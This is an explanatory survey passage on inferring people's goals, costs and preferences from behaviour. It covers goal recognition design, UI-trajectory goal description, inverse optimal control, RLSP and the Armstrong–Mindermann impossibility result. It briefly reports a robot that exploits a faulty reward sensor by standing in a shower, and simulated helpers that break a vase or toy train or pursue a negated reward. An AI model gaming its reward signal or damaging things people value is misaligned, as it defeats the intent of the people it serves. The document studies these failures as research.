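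To calculate the wcd for two goals, Keren and colleagues imagine two travellers who start together, one bound for each goal. An ordinary planner finds the joint plan with the fewest total steps, subtracting a small amount from the total for each step the travellers take together. This keeps them together for as long as possible, but the amount must be too small to justify a detour. In the airport, where a gate is 6 steps away, any amount below 1/6 per shared step is safe. The wcd is the number of steps before the travellers separate. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for every pair, and the largest result is the wcd of the whole environment.

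The method then looks for actions to remove without making any goal harder to reach. It chooses the set of removals that gives the lowest worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), and if several sets tie, it chooses the smallest. The search only has to try removing actions from the two plans that share the longest opening sequence, since removing any other action leaves both plans in place.

In tests with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, this search lowered the wcd in 47% of problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in parcel delivery and 9% in Blocks World. When it succeeded, it lowered the wcd by an average of about 3.4 steps in the first three domains and 1 step in Blocks World. In most of these problems, the search found no way to reduce the ambiguity without making someone's trip longer.

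The small map is one of the difficult cases. The Bakery and the Pharmacy each have only one optimal plan, and both plans start with the tram. Closing the tram line would raise the cost of both trips from 4 to 9. A new express tram from Home to the Pharmacy, with a cost of 3, would separate the two groups of travellers, but Keren and colleagues consider only removals.

The wcd also depends on the assumption that people act optimally. Going to the Library by tram costs 5, only 1 more than the optimal plan. If the observer allows for plans that cost up to 1 more than the optimum, the wcd for the original two destinations rises from 0 to 1. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren and colleagues extended the measure to people who act suboptimally, either deliberately or naively. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) takes a data-driven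 approach to such behaviour and reports experiments in which redesigned environments made real people's goals easier to recognise.

When the environment can't change, an observer can still work out in advance where the ambiguity ends. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) compare the lowest-cost route that includes the observations with the lowest-cost route overall. They prove that, for a traveller on a map, the ranking of destinations depends only on the starting point and the present location. For each destination, the observer takes the cost of getting there from the present location and subtracts the cost of getting there from the starting point. The destination with the lowest result ranks first. At the Junction, this gives 2 − 4 = −2 for the Bakery and the Pharmacy, and 3 − 4 = −1 for the Library. Airport security staff could calculate these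 numbers for every spot in the terminal and watch only the places where a particular gate becomes the most likely destination.

Some ties come from the formula rather than the person's behaviour, because the 2010 method ignores how many optimal plans a goal has. In one of Masters and Sardina's grids, it rates a destination with 2 optimal routes just as likely as one with 3,003.

### A goal that is missing from the list

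Suppose nobody has told the observer about the new Pharmacy, and a person going there boards the tram. The recogniser compares only the Bakery and the Library, and gives the Bakery a probability of 0.79, as it did before the Pharmacy opened. If the Pharmacy were on its list, that probability would be 0.44. The observer cannot detect the error from the calculation, because someone going to the Bakery would also take the tram.

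The confidence comes from the last step of Bayes' rule, which divides each goal's result by the total for all the listed goals. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021) justifies this step by assuming that the listed goals cover every possibility and exclude one another. If a person needs both bread and medicine, the second assumption fails even when both shops are on the list.

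Later steps can expose the mistake if the observer looks at the probabilities before the division. Suppose people can also walk back from the Pharmacy to the Junction at a cost of 2. Once the person has walked to the Pharmacy, continuing to the Bakery would bring the total to 8 and continuing to the Library would bring it to 9, compared with 4 for either direct trip. Under the 2010 formula, this behaviour has a probability of 0.018 if the goal is the Bakery and 0.007 if it is the Library. These low values suggest that neither goal is right. After the division, however, the Bakery still has a probability of 0.73.

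Listing every conceivable destination would avoid this error, but it can make the other problem worse. The wcd is the maximum over all pairs of goals, so adding a goal can raise it but never lower it.

### What the person wanted from the result

Many conditions hold at the end of any plan. When the traveller reaches the Bakery, they are also indoors, away from home and near an oven. If ten conditions hold at the end, and any combination of them could be the goal, there are 1,023 possible goals.

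We can rule out some of these goals by comparing plan costs. A person who only wanted to get out of the house could have stopped at the Junction, at a cost of 2. But costs can't distinguish "at the Bakery" from "indoors at the Bakery", because the same plan achieves both.

They also don't show what the goal is for. The trip costs 4 whether the person wants bread, company or wages. A helper needs to know which, since it might bring a shopping bag for bread, reserve a table for company or check the time for work. Watching what the person does next would help, but each answer leaves a further purpose to infer, such as whether the bread is for breakfast or for a sick neighbour.

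### Describing a goal from screen actions

If a fixed list of goals is too narrow, a recogniser can write its own description of the goal. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues at Google set this task in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (2025), using two collections of recordings of people carrying out given instructions. Mind2Web covers websites and Android in the Zoo covers phones, and researchers had built both to train software that follows instructions. Berkovitch and colleagues reversed the task by showing a recogniser the screens and actions and asking it for the instruction.

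Two descriptions can mean the same thing in different words, so the scoring depends on what would count as success. Description A *satisfies* description B if every reasonable way of doing A also achieves B. For example, buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the reverse. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and match partially if only one does.

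Two people who had not seen the recordings before wrote descriptions for 50 tasks from each collection. Berkovitch and colleagues also tested spring 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and checked 100 descriptions by hand for each model on each collection. The table gives the percentage of full matches.

| Descriptions compared | Websites | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| People and the original instruction | 80 | 76 |
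| The two people with each other | 81 | 94 |
| GPT-4 and the original instruction | 44 | 59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and the original instruction | 58 | 57 |

The model scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The human scores are more informative, because some of the errors come from the recordings. In one recording, the instruction was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest on the page, and both people wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck. In another kind of case, the instruction was to turn on the Wi-Fi, but it was already on, so the recording showed only someone opening the settings.

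On phones, the two people agreed with each other much more often than with the true instruction, so observers who agree may be making the same natural guess. On websites, all three descriptions matched in 72% of the recordings.

Many of the remaining disagreements were about how specific the goal was. After watching someone book a table at a sushi restaurant, an observer can't tell whether they wanted that restaurant, any sushi or any meal nearby. Gemini tended to include too much detail and GPT-4 too little. If a user who wanted recent news about Apple shares opened a particular article, a model would name that article as the goal, though the user could hardly have known about it beforehand.

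The test was also easier than inferring goals from everyday use. Each recording showed one completed task, and each web task stayed within a single site. Berkovitch and colleagues expect real users to switch between tasks, change their minds and make more mistakes.

### From screenshots to long-term goals

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, tried to infer much broader goals. Their system, Tempo, takes screenshots of a person's computer use and groups them into four levels. Single operations, such as a search, form actions, actions form recurring activities, and activities serve *strivings*, the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for pursuits that a person keeps returning to. Before the recording starts, the person answers twelve questions about their roles, routines and priorities. Afterwards they can rewrite, move, merge or delete what Tempo has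 inferred, and it keeps their corrections unchanged in later rounds.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated its results on a scale from −3 to +3. They gave 80% of the strivings a score of at least 1 for accuracy, but two simpler versions, one without the questionnaire and one that also lacked the intermediate levels, both reached 79%. The versions differed more on other questions. With the questionnaire, 87% of strivings were rated positively for reflecting the person's priorities, compared with 73% without it. The intermediate levels made the set of strivings as a whole more representative of what people were working towards.

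Three versions of the system attributed different goals to one participant, who was developing a game, and he could have had all three in the same week. The simplest version described him as improving the feel of the game through play-testing, the version with levels as building AI systems for interactive stories, and the full version as establishing a professional identity outside his studies.

Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or better models can't always settle such questions. Someone comparing house prices and schools in another city may want stability for a growing family, or to leave a place where they no longer belong. Tempo made this kind of mistake when it interpreted a researcher's messages about administering a research project as an effort to build a community, until the researcher removed the evidence. The questionnaire sometimes caused errors too, and one participant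 objected that they were "not pivoting to a career as a software engineer".

These ratings are weaker evidence than Google's scores because nobody had an independent record of the true goals. People readily accept vague, flattering descriptions as uniquely their own (the Barnum effect), and Sapkota and colleagues saw some participants approve strivings without checking the evidence. One participant rejected a striving but admitted to not knowing the right one. Some also behaved differently because they were being recorded, such as by working harder or blocking WhatsApp. A week is too short to show whether the strivings last, and one editing session cannot show whether corrections improve later inferences.

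The two studies suggest that an observer can often identify the task a person has just completed, but is less reliable at judging how specific the person's wish was. The person's own account of why they did the task adds information that isn't on the screen.

### Learning what a person usually wants

When two goals fit the behaviour equally well, a record of the person's earlier goals can break the tie. Gusmão and colleagues estimate the prior by counting. They run a recogniser on many earlier episodes, using equal priors so that early guesses don't reinforce themselves, and check each answer against the true goal. If C(G) is the number of correct answers that included goal G, and there are n candidates, the new prior is

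P(G) = (k + C(G)) / (kn + the sum of all the counts).

The constant k adds a few imaginary episodes to each goal, so that a goal the person has never pursued doesn't get a probability of zero.

Suppose the observer has correctly recognised ten earlier trips, seven to the Pharmacy, two to the Bakery and one to the Library. With k = 1, the priors are 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13. After a new tram ride, the probabilities are 0.69 for the Pharmacy, 0.26 for the Bakery and 0.05 for the Library. The Pharmacy is still 8/3 times as likely as the Bakery, as it was before the ride, so the observer favours the Pharmacy over the Bakery only because of past trips.

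Gusmão and colleagues tested a landmark-based recogniser in Blocks World with 10% of the plan visible. Without a learned prior, it ranked the true goal first, alone or tied, in 22% of problems. A learned prior raised this to 44% when the simulated person had pursued one favourite goal half the time, and to 68% when they had always pursued the same goal, though a person with only one goal is an easy case. In parcel delivery, the corresponding figures were 62%, 80% and 100%.

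A learned prior can also reduce accuracy. With the whole Blocks World plan visible, accuracy fell from 100% to 66% when the simulated person had varied goals. Without the prior, the recogniser returned an average of 1.5 goals per problem, and a tie counted as a success if it included the true goal. With the prior, it returned only one goal, so it probably chose the wrong one in some of those ties. The estimated priors were also often far from the true frequencies, which Gusmão and colleagues attribute to having too few episodes.

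The method works best for people with stable habits. If a regular Pharmacy customer wants bread one day, the method makes the recogniser more confident in the wrong answer. It also can't add a goal that is missing from the list, since it only divides probability among the goals already there.

### Observers that go and look

An observer can also act to get the missing information. Suppose a helper gains 10 for correctly predicting the person's destination and nothing otherwise, and loses 2 by going to the Junction to watch. If the helper guesses after the tram ride, with all three destinations on the list and equal priors, the expected gain is 4.4. If it goes to the Junction and sees which road the person takes, the gain is 10 − 2 = 8. With the learned prior, the expected gain from guessing is 6.9, so going to the Junction is still better, but by a smaller margin. Watching the tram ride more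 closely would not help, because travellers to the Bakery and the Pharmacy do the same thing there.

In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) make deciding when to look part of the observer's own planning. They use a *partially observable* MDP, in which the planner doesn't see the whole state and keeps a probability for each possible state. In one simulation, a person walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits for the observer to open it. At each step, the observer can do its own work for a reward of 10 or check where the person is for a reward of −2. Opening the right door when the person is there gives a reward of 100, and a mistake gives −100.

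The best policy works for the first few steps, when a look would reveal little, and then checks on the person. If the person is waiting at a door, the observer opens it. Otherwise it goes back to work and checks again a few steps later. Over 1,000 simulated runs, this policy earned an average of 205. An observer that only worked earned 157, and one that attended only to the person earned 68. An observer that could always see the person without checking earned 223, so a few well-timed looks gave most of the benefit of constant watching.

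In a second simulation, the observer had to leave its workstation to see the person. It earned 103 on average, compared with 105 for an observer that could always see the person without leaving. Both tests were small, and the observer knew exactly how the person would move towards each goal. The planning software could not solve versions with more than about 6,000 states.

An observer who follows the person can see which shop they enter, and may see whether they buy bread or put on an apron. Watching helps less when different goals lead to the same visible behaviour. For example, a person who buys bread every morning may do so because they like the bread or because they like the walk.

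## Can one plan reveal costs and preferences as well as a goal?

A goal recogniser has to know what each action costs the person. An observer who knows the goal but not the costs can use the same reasoning to infer the costs from the plan. How much the plan reveals depends mainly on what options the person had. A choice between walking and taking a tram reveals little about the cost of either, but when a person can adjust a movement by any small amount, the movement they choose may reveal exactly how they weigh speed against effort.

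### What an optimal plan implies about costs

As before, an efficient traveller's walk from Home to the Library shows only that the direct route costs no more than the tram route. If the observer knows none of the costs, that means

w ≤ t + s,

where w is the cost of the direct walk, t the cost of the tram and s the cost of the walk from the Junction to the Library. This rules out very little. If each cost is a whole number from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 combinations, and 880 of them satisfy the inequality.

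A tram trip to the Bakery adds a second inequality, t + b ≤ w + s, where b is the cost of the walk from the Junction to the Bakery. The true costs satisfy both inequalities, but so does setting every cost to 1.

If the observer knows neither the goal nor the costs, even more explanations fit. Someone who boards the tram may be going to the Bakery, or may be going to the Library and dislike the direct walk enough to avoid it. The observer would need to know the costs to judge the Library unlikely, or know that the person is going to the Library to infer that w ≥ t + s.

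### Plans that no costs can explain

Morales and colleagues look for one set of action costs, each at least 1, that makes every plan in a collection optimal. Two earlier systems also needed the total cost of each plan, which tells us much more because it gives an equation. For example, if we knew that the tram route had a total cost of 5, we would know that t + s = 5.

Sometimes no set of costs works. Suppose that a person can travel directly between any two of three places, A, B and C. To get from A to B, the person goes through C, and to get from A to C, the same person goes through B. If both plans are optimal, then

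c(A→C) + c(C→B) ≤ c(A→B)

c(A→B) + c(B→C) ≤ c(A→C).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the costs that appear on both sides leaves

c(C→B) + c(B→C) ≤ 0.

This is impossible, because both costs are positive.

A single plan can also be impossible to explain with any choice of action costs. In a Blocks World example from Morales and colleagues, block D stands on C, and block B stands on A. The plan moves D to the table, then moves B to the table and puts A on B. The first two actions only move D, and the last four would reach the goal without them. The full plan therefore always costs more than the last four actions alone, however much those four cost.

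In either case, the observer may have inferred the wrong goal. Someone who goes from A to B through C may have wanted to stop at C, and someone who moves D may have wanted it on the table. Adding these conditions to the goals would make the plans reasonable again. But an observer who can always add another condition can explain any behaviour, so the observer needs some outside evidence for the conditions they add.

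### Fitting as many plans as possible

Because a perfect fit may not exist, Morales and colleagues look for costs that make as many of the plans optimal as possible. Their algorithm, LACFIPᵏ, works as follows:

1. For each observed plan, a planner generates up to k alternative plans with the same start and goal.
2. An optimisation program chooses a cost for each action, and checks whether each observed plan costs no more than its alternatives. It looks for the costs that make the largest number of observed plans pass.
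3. The program runs again with that number fixed, and chooses the costs with the smallest total.
4. Any action that appears in none of these plans gets a cost of 1.

After one walk to the Library, LACFIPᵏ would set w, t and s to 1. These costs explain the walk, but they come from the rule in step 3, not from the traveller. If the city rerouted the tram to run directly from Home to the Library, the tram and the walk would have the same learned cost, although the tram's true cost is lower by 2.

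Another version starts from approximate costs and changes them as little as possible. Suppose the observer's map gives the direct walk a cost of 6, the tram 2 and the second walk 3. After seeing the person take the direct walk, the observer could lower its cost to 5, raise the tram to 3 or raise the second walk to 4. Each is a change of 1, so the rule allows any of them, and none gives the direct walk its true cost of 4.

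Morales and colleagues tested LACFIPᵏ on a 10 × 10 grid and three standard planning domains: mixing cocktails (Barman), scheduling production orders (Openstacks) and delivering packages (Transport). They generated 100 plans for each of 50 problems in every domain, then drew random collections of 10, 100 or 1,000 plans. The table shows the average percentage of plans that were optimal under a baseline that gave every action a cost of 1, and under the costs from LACFIPᵏ with k = 100.

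| Domain | 10 plans: baseline | 10 plans: LACFIPᵏ | 100 plans: baseline | 100 plans: LACFIPᵏ | 1,000 plans: baseline | 1,000 plans: LACFIPᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 27 | 54 | 46 | 35 | 37 | 37 |
| Barman | 17 | 100 | 18 | 65 | 6 | 8 |
| Openstacks | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Transport | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Larger collections are generally harder to fit, because they contain more conflicts and redundant actions. Morales and colleagues describe LACFIPᵏ as consistently better than the baseline, but it does worse in several cells. This can happen because it compares each plan with only k alternatives, and a plan outside that set may have a lower cost. It is guaranteed to find the best possible fit only when it compares each plan with every alternative. Raising k to 1,000 increased the result for 10 grid plans from 54% to 81%, but at that setting the algorithm exceeded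 the 30-minute limit in Openstacks and Transport.

They also tried to make the observed plans the only optimal ones. This worked for 80% of the plans in the small grid collections with k = 1,000, but for none in Barman. One obstacle is that two plans with the same actions in a different order always have the same total cost, so no choice of costs can make one optimal without the other.

The experiments measure how well the learned costs fit the plans, but a good fit does not show that the costs are right. Morales and colleagues did not compare the learned costs with the true ones or use them to predict new trips.

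### Why a smooth movement reveals more

Now suppose that a person moves a cursor along a line towards a button. Let xₖ be the cursor's position after step k and uₖ the distance it moved in that step. The person dislikes being far from the button and dislikes large movements, and minimises the sum over all steps of

a(xₖ − g)² + buₖ²,

where g is the button's position and a and b are unknown weights.

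If the cursor's path is optimal, changing one position slightly cannot lower the total cost. Move xₖ to the right by a tiny amount and leave all the other positions alone. The movement before it then becomes slightly larger and the movement after it slightly smaller. If the cost fell, the person should have made this change, and if it rose, the person should have moved xₖ slightly to the left. For a tiny change, the effect on the cost must therefore be zero, which gives

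a(xₖ − g) = b(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ).

Suppose that the cursor goes from 8 to 4, then to 2 and then to 1. The movements are −4, −2 and −1. Applying the equation at positions 4 and 2 gives

a(4 − g) = 2b

a(2 − g) = b.

The only solution is g = 0 and a = b/2. While the cursor is still at position 1, the observer has worked out where the person is going and how they trade distance against effort. Only the common scale of a and b remains unknown. If a were 4b/3, the person would have covered two thirds of the remaining distance at each step, for example going from 9 to 3 to 1.

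The traveller on the small map cannot replace a little of the walk with a little more of the tram, so the route stays the same over a wide range of costs. Observing it therefore gives only inequalities on those costs. The cursor's path changes whenever the ratio of the weights changes, so its optimality conditions are equations in the weights.

Inequalities return when a smooth control reaches its limit. A driver who presses the accelerator to the floor may have wanted to go exactly that fast or much faster. In *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, Molloy, Ford and Perez (2020) use the equations only when the control is inside its limits. At the limit, they know only that no permitted change would lower the cost. Their method still tracks the movement at those moments, but adds no equation for the control.

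### The recovery matrix

Control engineers call this kind of inference inverse optimal control. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) show how to tell whether part of one movement contains enough information to find the weights. They assume that the observer knows how the controls change the state and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as the squared position and squared movement in the cursor example.

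The observer doesn't see what happens after the recorded part, but the person was already taking it into account. Jin and colleagues summarise this future with a *costate*, a list with one number for each state variable. Each number measures how much the later cost would change if that variable were slightly different at the end of the recording. They then combine the optimality equations so that only the feature weights and this one costate remain unknown:

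H × (weights, costate) = 0.

H is the *recovery matrix*, which the observer can calculate from the recorded movement. In the cursor example, let the observer know that the button is at 0 and see only the movements from 8 to 4 and from 4 to 2. With λ as the costate, the equations are

12a − 8b + λ = 0

4a − 4b + λ = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8a = 4b, so a = b/2 as before. The observer also learns that λ = 2b, without seeing any later movement.

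With F features and n state variables, there are F + n unknowns. The weights are determined up to scale if

rank of H = F + n − 1.

The number of independent equations needed is one less than the number of unknowns, because doubling all the weights and the costate gives another solution. The cursor has two features and one state variable, so the required rank is 2. The two equations above are independent, so they are sufficient.

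Additional observations usually raise the rank or leave it unchanged. With m control variables, the observer needs at least (F + n − 1)/m observations, rounded up. If the list includes a feature the person doesn't care about and the rank condition holds, that feature gets a weight of zero. If the list omits an important feature, the rank may rise to F + n. The only solution is then all zeros, so the observer can tell that the list is wrong.

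If two different sets of weights explain the whole movement, the rank cannot reach the required value. This can happen when the list is too broad, for example if it includes a potential-shaping term that does not affect behaviour.

Jin and colleagues first compared their method, the recovery matrix, with older ones on a simulated system with two state variables that settled quickly towards rest. The older methods, which ignored what happened after the recording, needed about 25 observations to find the right weights when the recording started at step 1, and about 60 when it started at step 3. For some later starts, they gave wrong weights until the recording included the end of the movement. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 observations, wherever the recording started.

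They then simulated a robot arm with two joints, whose cost was a weighted sum of the squared torques at the joints. The whole movement took one second and provided 2,000 observations. In theory three observations could be enough, but with a little measurement noise the method used 65 on average, and with 100 times as much noise it used 289. The average error in the weights stayed below 0.2%. Adding four irrelevant features at an intermediate noise level raised the average number of observations from 101 to 414 and the error from 0.17% to 0.32%.

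### Uninformative and noisy movements

A person who sits still at a comfortable resting point may be behaving optimally, but gives the observer no way to compare the weights. Some movements are almost as uninformative. Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco (2024) analysed this problem for two methods related to the recovery matrix in *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle*. They concentrated on linear systems with two state variables, such as the position and speed of a hand, and a squared cost for each variable and for the control.

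They found that neither method can recover the weights if the system glides to rest with all its variables shrinking in fixed proportion. Suppose the speed of a hand is always half its distance from the target. Every later observation is then a smaller copy of the first. One of their examples has four unknowns (two weights and two costates), but the movement gives only three independent equations, however long it is observed.

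A movement that overshoots and swings back is more informative, because the proportions keep changing. When Islam and colleagues simulated such movements, the method that allows small errors in all the optimality conditions recovered the weights. The method that requires the costate equation to hold exactly sometimes failed, because the system was too unstable without control or the movement began in an unfavourable state. The first method's success was shown in simulation, whereas the failure for the simple glide is proved.

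Noise is a more general problem. Suppose that the cursor's third position is really 2, but the observer measures it as 2.1. If the button's position is also unknown, the equations become

a(4 − g) = 2.1b

a(2.1 − g) = 0.8b.

Now a is about 0.68b instead of 0.5b, and the button appears to be at 0.93 instead of 0. An error of 0.1 in one position has become an error of 0.93 in the inferred goal. The method magnifies small errors because it relies on differences between successive movements.

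Many fast methods compute the weights that come closest to satisfying the optimality equations on the measured data. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, argue that researchers should stop using this approach in its current form on human movement. They cite Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), who found large errors with only 0.1° of noise in the joint angles of a simulated arm. Jin and colleagues tested joint-angle noise only up to about 0.06°, so their good results don't show that the recovery matrix would work with noisier human data. Bečanović and colleagues did not test the recovery matrix.

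Bečanović and colleagues propose searching for a movement as well as the weights. The movement must satisfy the optimality equations exactly, and the computer chooses the one closest to the measurements, so it no longer has to treat every tremor or sensor error as something the person intended. An older method solves the whole movement problem again for every set of weights it tries. Putting the optimality equations directly into the search avoids this and reduced the average time from 8.2 to 0.55 seconds.

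Bečanović and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm reaching for a target, with five possible costs and between 0.1° and 10° of noise at each joint. The method recovered the movement well even with heavy noise. It also recovered the weights at most noise levels, but at some it found a very similar movement with quite different weights. This happened because some costs, such as those for joint speed and for jerky motion, lead to similar movements. More varied movements would help distinguish the two sets of weights. The method also assumes that the arm stays within its limits, and it was not tested on real people.

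### What a single state reveals

An observer who arrives too late to see a person act can still infer something about that person's preferences from the state of the environment. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. She forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. But Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is intact, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

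The strength of this evidence depends on how easily Alice could have broken the vase. Suppose there are two equally short ways across the room, and the vase stands in one of them. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, she picks a way at random and leaves it intact with probability 1/2 on each crossing. If she cares, she always avoids it. If the two possibilities are equally likely at first and the vase stays intact, the probability that she cares is 0.67 after one crossing and 0.97 after five. The robot needs to see only the intact vase, as long as it knows how often she has crossed. An undamaged carpet is much weaker evidence, because walking on a carpet doesn't damage it.

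Shah and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL, but adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀.

Here θ again lists the feature weights. The algorithm starts with some weights and calculates how probable each past is, given those weights and the present state. For each past, it works out how the weights should change to make that past more likely, as if it were an ordinary demonstration. It averages these changes, giving more influence to the more probable pasts. Then it updates the weights and repeats. It does these calculations step by step through time, so it doesn't have to list every past separately.

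The robot combines the inferred reward with the reward for its instructions, because a robot that followed only the inferred reward would often do nothing. The inferred reward usually rates the present state very highly, since the inference method assumes that Alice was trying to bring that state about.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated worlds against three other robots. One followed only its instructions, one also avoided changing any feature of the present state, and one avoided actions that made other states harder to reach. The table shows which robots behaved as Alice wanted.

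| Test | Instructions only | Avoids changes | Keeps states reachable | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the door without breaking a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without being told to | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep a train running without being told to | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that was far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

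In the toy train test, the robot that avoided changes broke the train to keep it in the same place. RLSP gave no importance to the train's location, since Alice's preferences did not help explain it. In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. It knew that the basket had been empty and now held two apples, inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and picked more.

In the test with the running train, Alice had started with two batteries and now had one, and the train was still working. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run but also that she disliked having batteries, since using up a battery fits both explanations. The mistake did no harm here because putting the battery in the train satisfied both inferred preferences, but it could matter if the robot had to decide whether to throw away a spare battery.

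RLSP failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so its condition gave the robot almost no information about her preferences, and the robot broke it on the way to a different destination. This failure depends on the robot knowing where Alice started. If she might have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would pass the vase, and its survival would again be evidence that she cared.

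Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. Programmers wrote the list of features by hand, and the robot knew how the world worked. The second assumption is hard to avoid when the robot sees only one state. To learn anything from apples in a basket under a tree, for example, the robot has to know how likely the apples were to fall in by themselves.

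## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they plan?

All the methods so far assume something about how people choose, usually that they take the best option or are Boltzmann-rational. Real people forget, procrastinate and misjudge, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't drop such assumptions and learn both what a person wants and how they plan from behaviour alone, even if the observer can predict everything the person will do. This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which remains even under a correct model of choice, because the inferred reward can be the exact opposite of the true one.

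### A planning process and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and the planning process p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's skills and biases. The observer knows the person's policy π and how the environment works. A pair is *compatible* with the policy if

p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward function R belongs to some pair (p, R) compatible with the policy π, meaning that the planning process p returns π when given R, or p(R) = π. To prove it, take the planning process that returns π for every reward function. The policy doesn't narrow down the planning process much either, since any process that can produce π from some reward function also belongs to a compatible pair.

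Suppose a traveller always walks from Home to the Library, and would also walk to the Library from the Junction. Most people would say that this traveller wants to be at the Library. It sounds absurd to say that the traveller wants to be at the Bakery but has a planning process that always leads to the Library, yet this explanation also predicts every step correctly.

Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem. To calculate how probable a policy is under a given reward function, the observer has to add up the possibilities for the planning process:

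P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The prior P(p) has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

### How badly a helper could do

The *regret* of a policy is the best possible return minus the return the policy earns. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a bound on regret for a robot whose reward sensor may be faulty. In their example, water short-circuits the sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

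Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to a helper that sees a person's imperfect policy instead of a faulty sensor reading. For any policy π that the helper follows,

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R).

Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

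The proof compares a reward function with its negative. Let rewards range from −1 to 1, and let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best possible return M and the worst possible return m. If the helper's return under R is G, its regret is M − G. Under −R, the best possible return is −m and the helper's return is −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one is half of that or more.

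For example, suppose a helper must take someone to the Library or the Bakery, and that arriving at either could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If the helper always chooses the Library, its regret could be as high as 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1. Without further assumptions, watching the person first does not let the helper guarantee a lower expected regret.

### Three degenerate explanations

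Armstrong and Mindermann give three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. Here they are for the traveller who always walks to the Library.

| Planning process | Reward function | On the map | What a helper would do to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The traveller walks to the Library but doesn't care where they end up | Anything, since all actions are equally good |
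| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does in each state, 0 for anything else | At Home, walking has a reward of 1 and the tram 0 | Make the person do what they already do, including their mistakes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does in each state, 0 for anything else | At Home, walking has a reward of −1 and the tram 0 | Put the person on the tram, then send them to the Bakery |

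Cao and colleagues had the greedy pair's kind of reward function in mind when they warned that some solutions merely restate the policy.

Every sensible explanation of a policy as a planning process p applied to a reward function R also has an opposite that fits equally well. Let −p be the process that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then applying −p to −R gives p(R), the observed policy. Suppose the traveller gains 10 at the Library and nothing at the Bakery, incurs the usual penalties and does not discount future rewards.

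| Trip from Home | Total under the true reward | Total under its negative |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the Library | 6 | −6 |
| Tram, then walk to the Library | 5 | −5 |
| Tram, then walk to the Bakery | −4 | 4 |

A traveller who picks the highest total in the first column walks to the Library, and so does one who picks the lowest total in the second. But a helper that believed the second explanation and tried to maximise the reward in the second column would take the traveller to the Bakery, the worst of the three trips under the true reward.

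### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make the principle precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

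Suppose the shortest program for a policy is 1,000 bits long. Any compatible pair can generate the policy by applying the process to the reward function. If the instruction to apply it takes 20 bits, every compatible pair must be at least 980 bits long, because a shorter pair would give a program for the policy of under 1,000 bits. A few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The greedy pair, for example, needs only "give 1 if this is what the policy does, otherwise 0" and "take the action with the highest reward". If these take 20 bits together, the greedy pair is at most 1,020 bits long, which is within 40 bits of the simplest possible pair.

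They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than this. A realistic pair has to specify how far each of a person's decisions falls short of what they want. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would need to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds, so choosing one pair requires many decisions that the policy doesn't settle.

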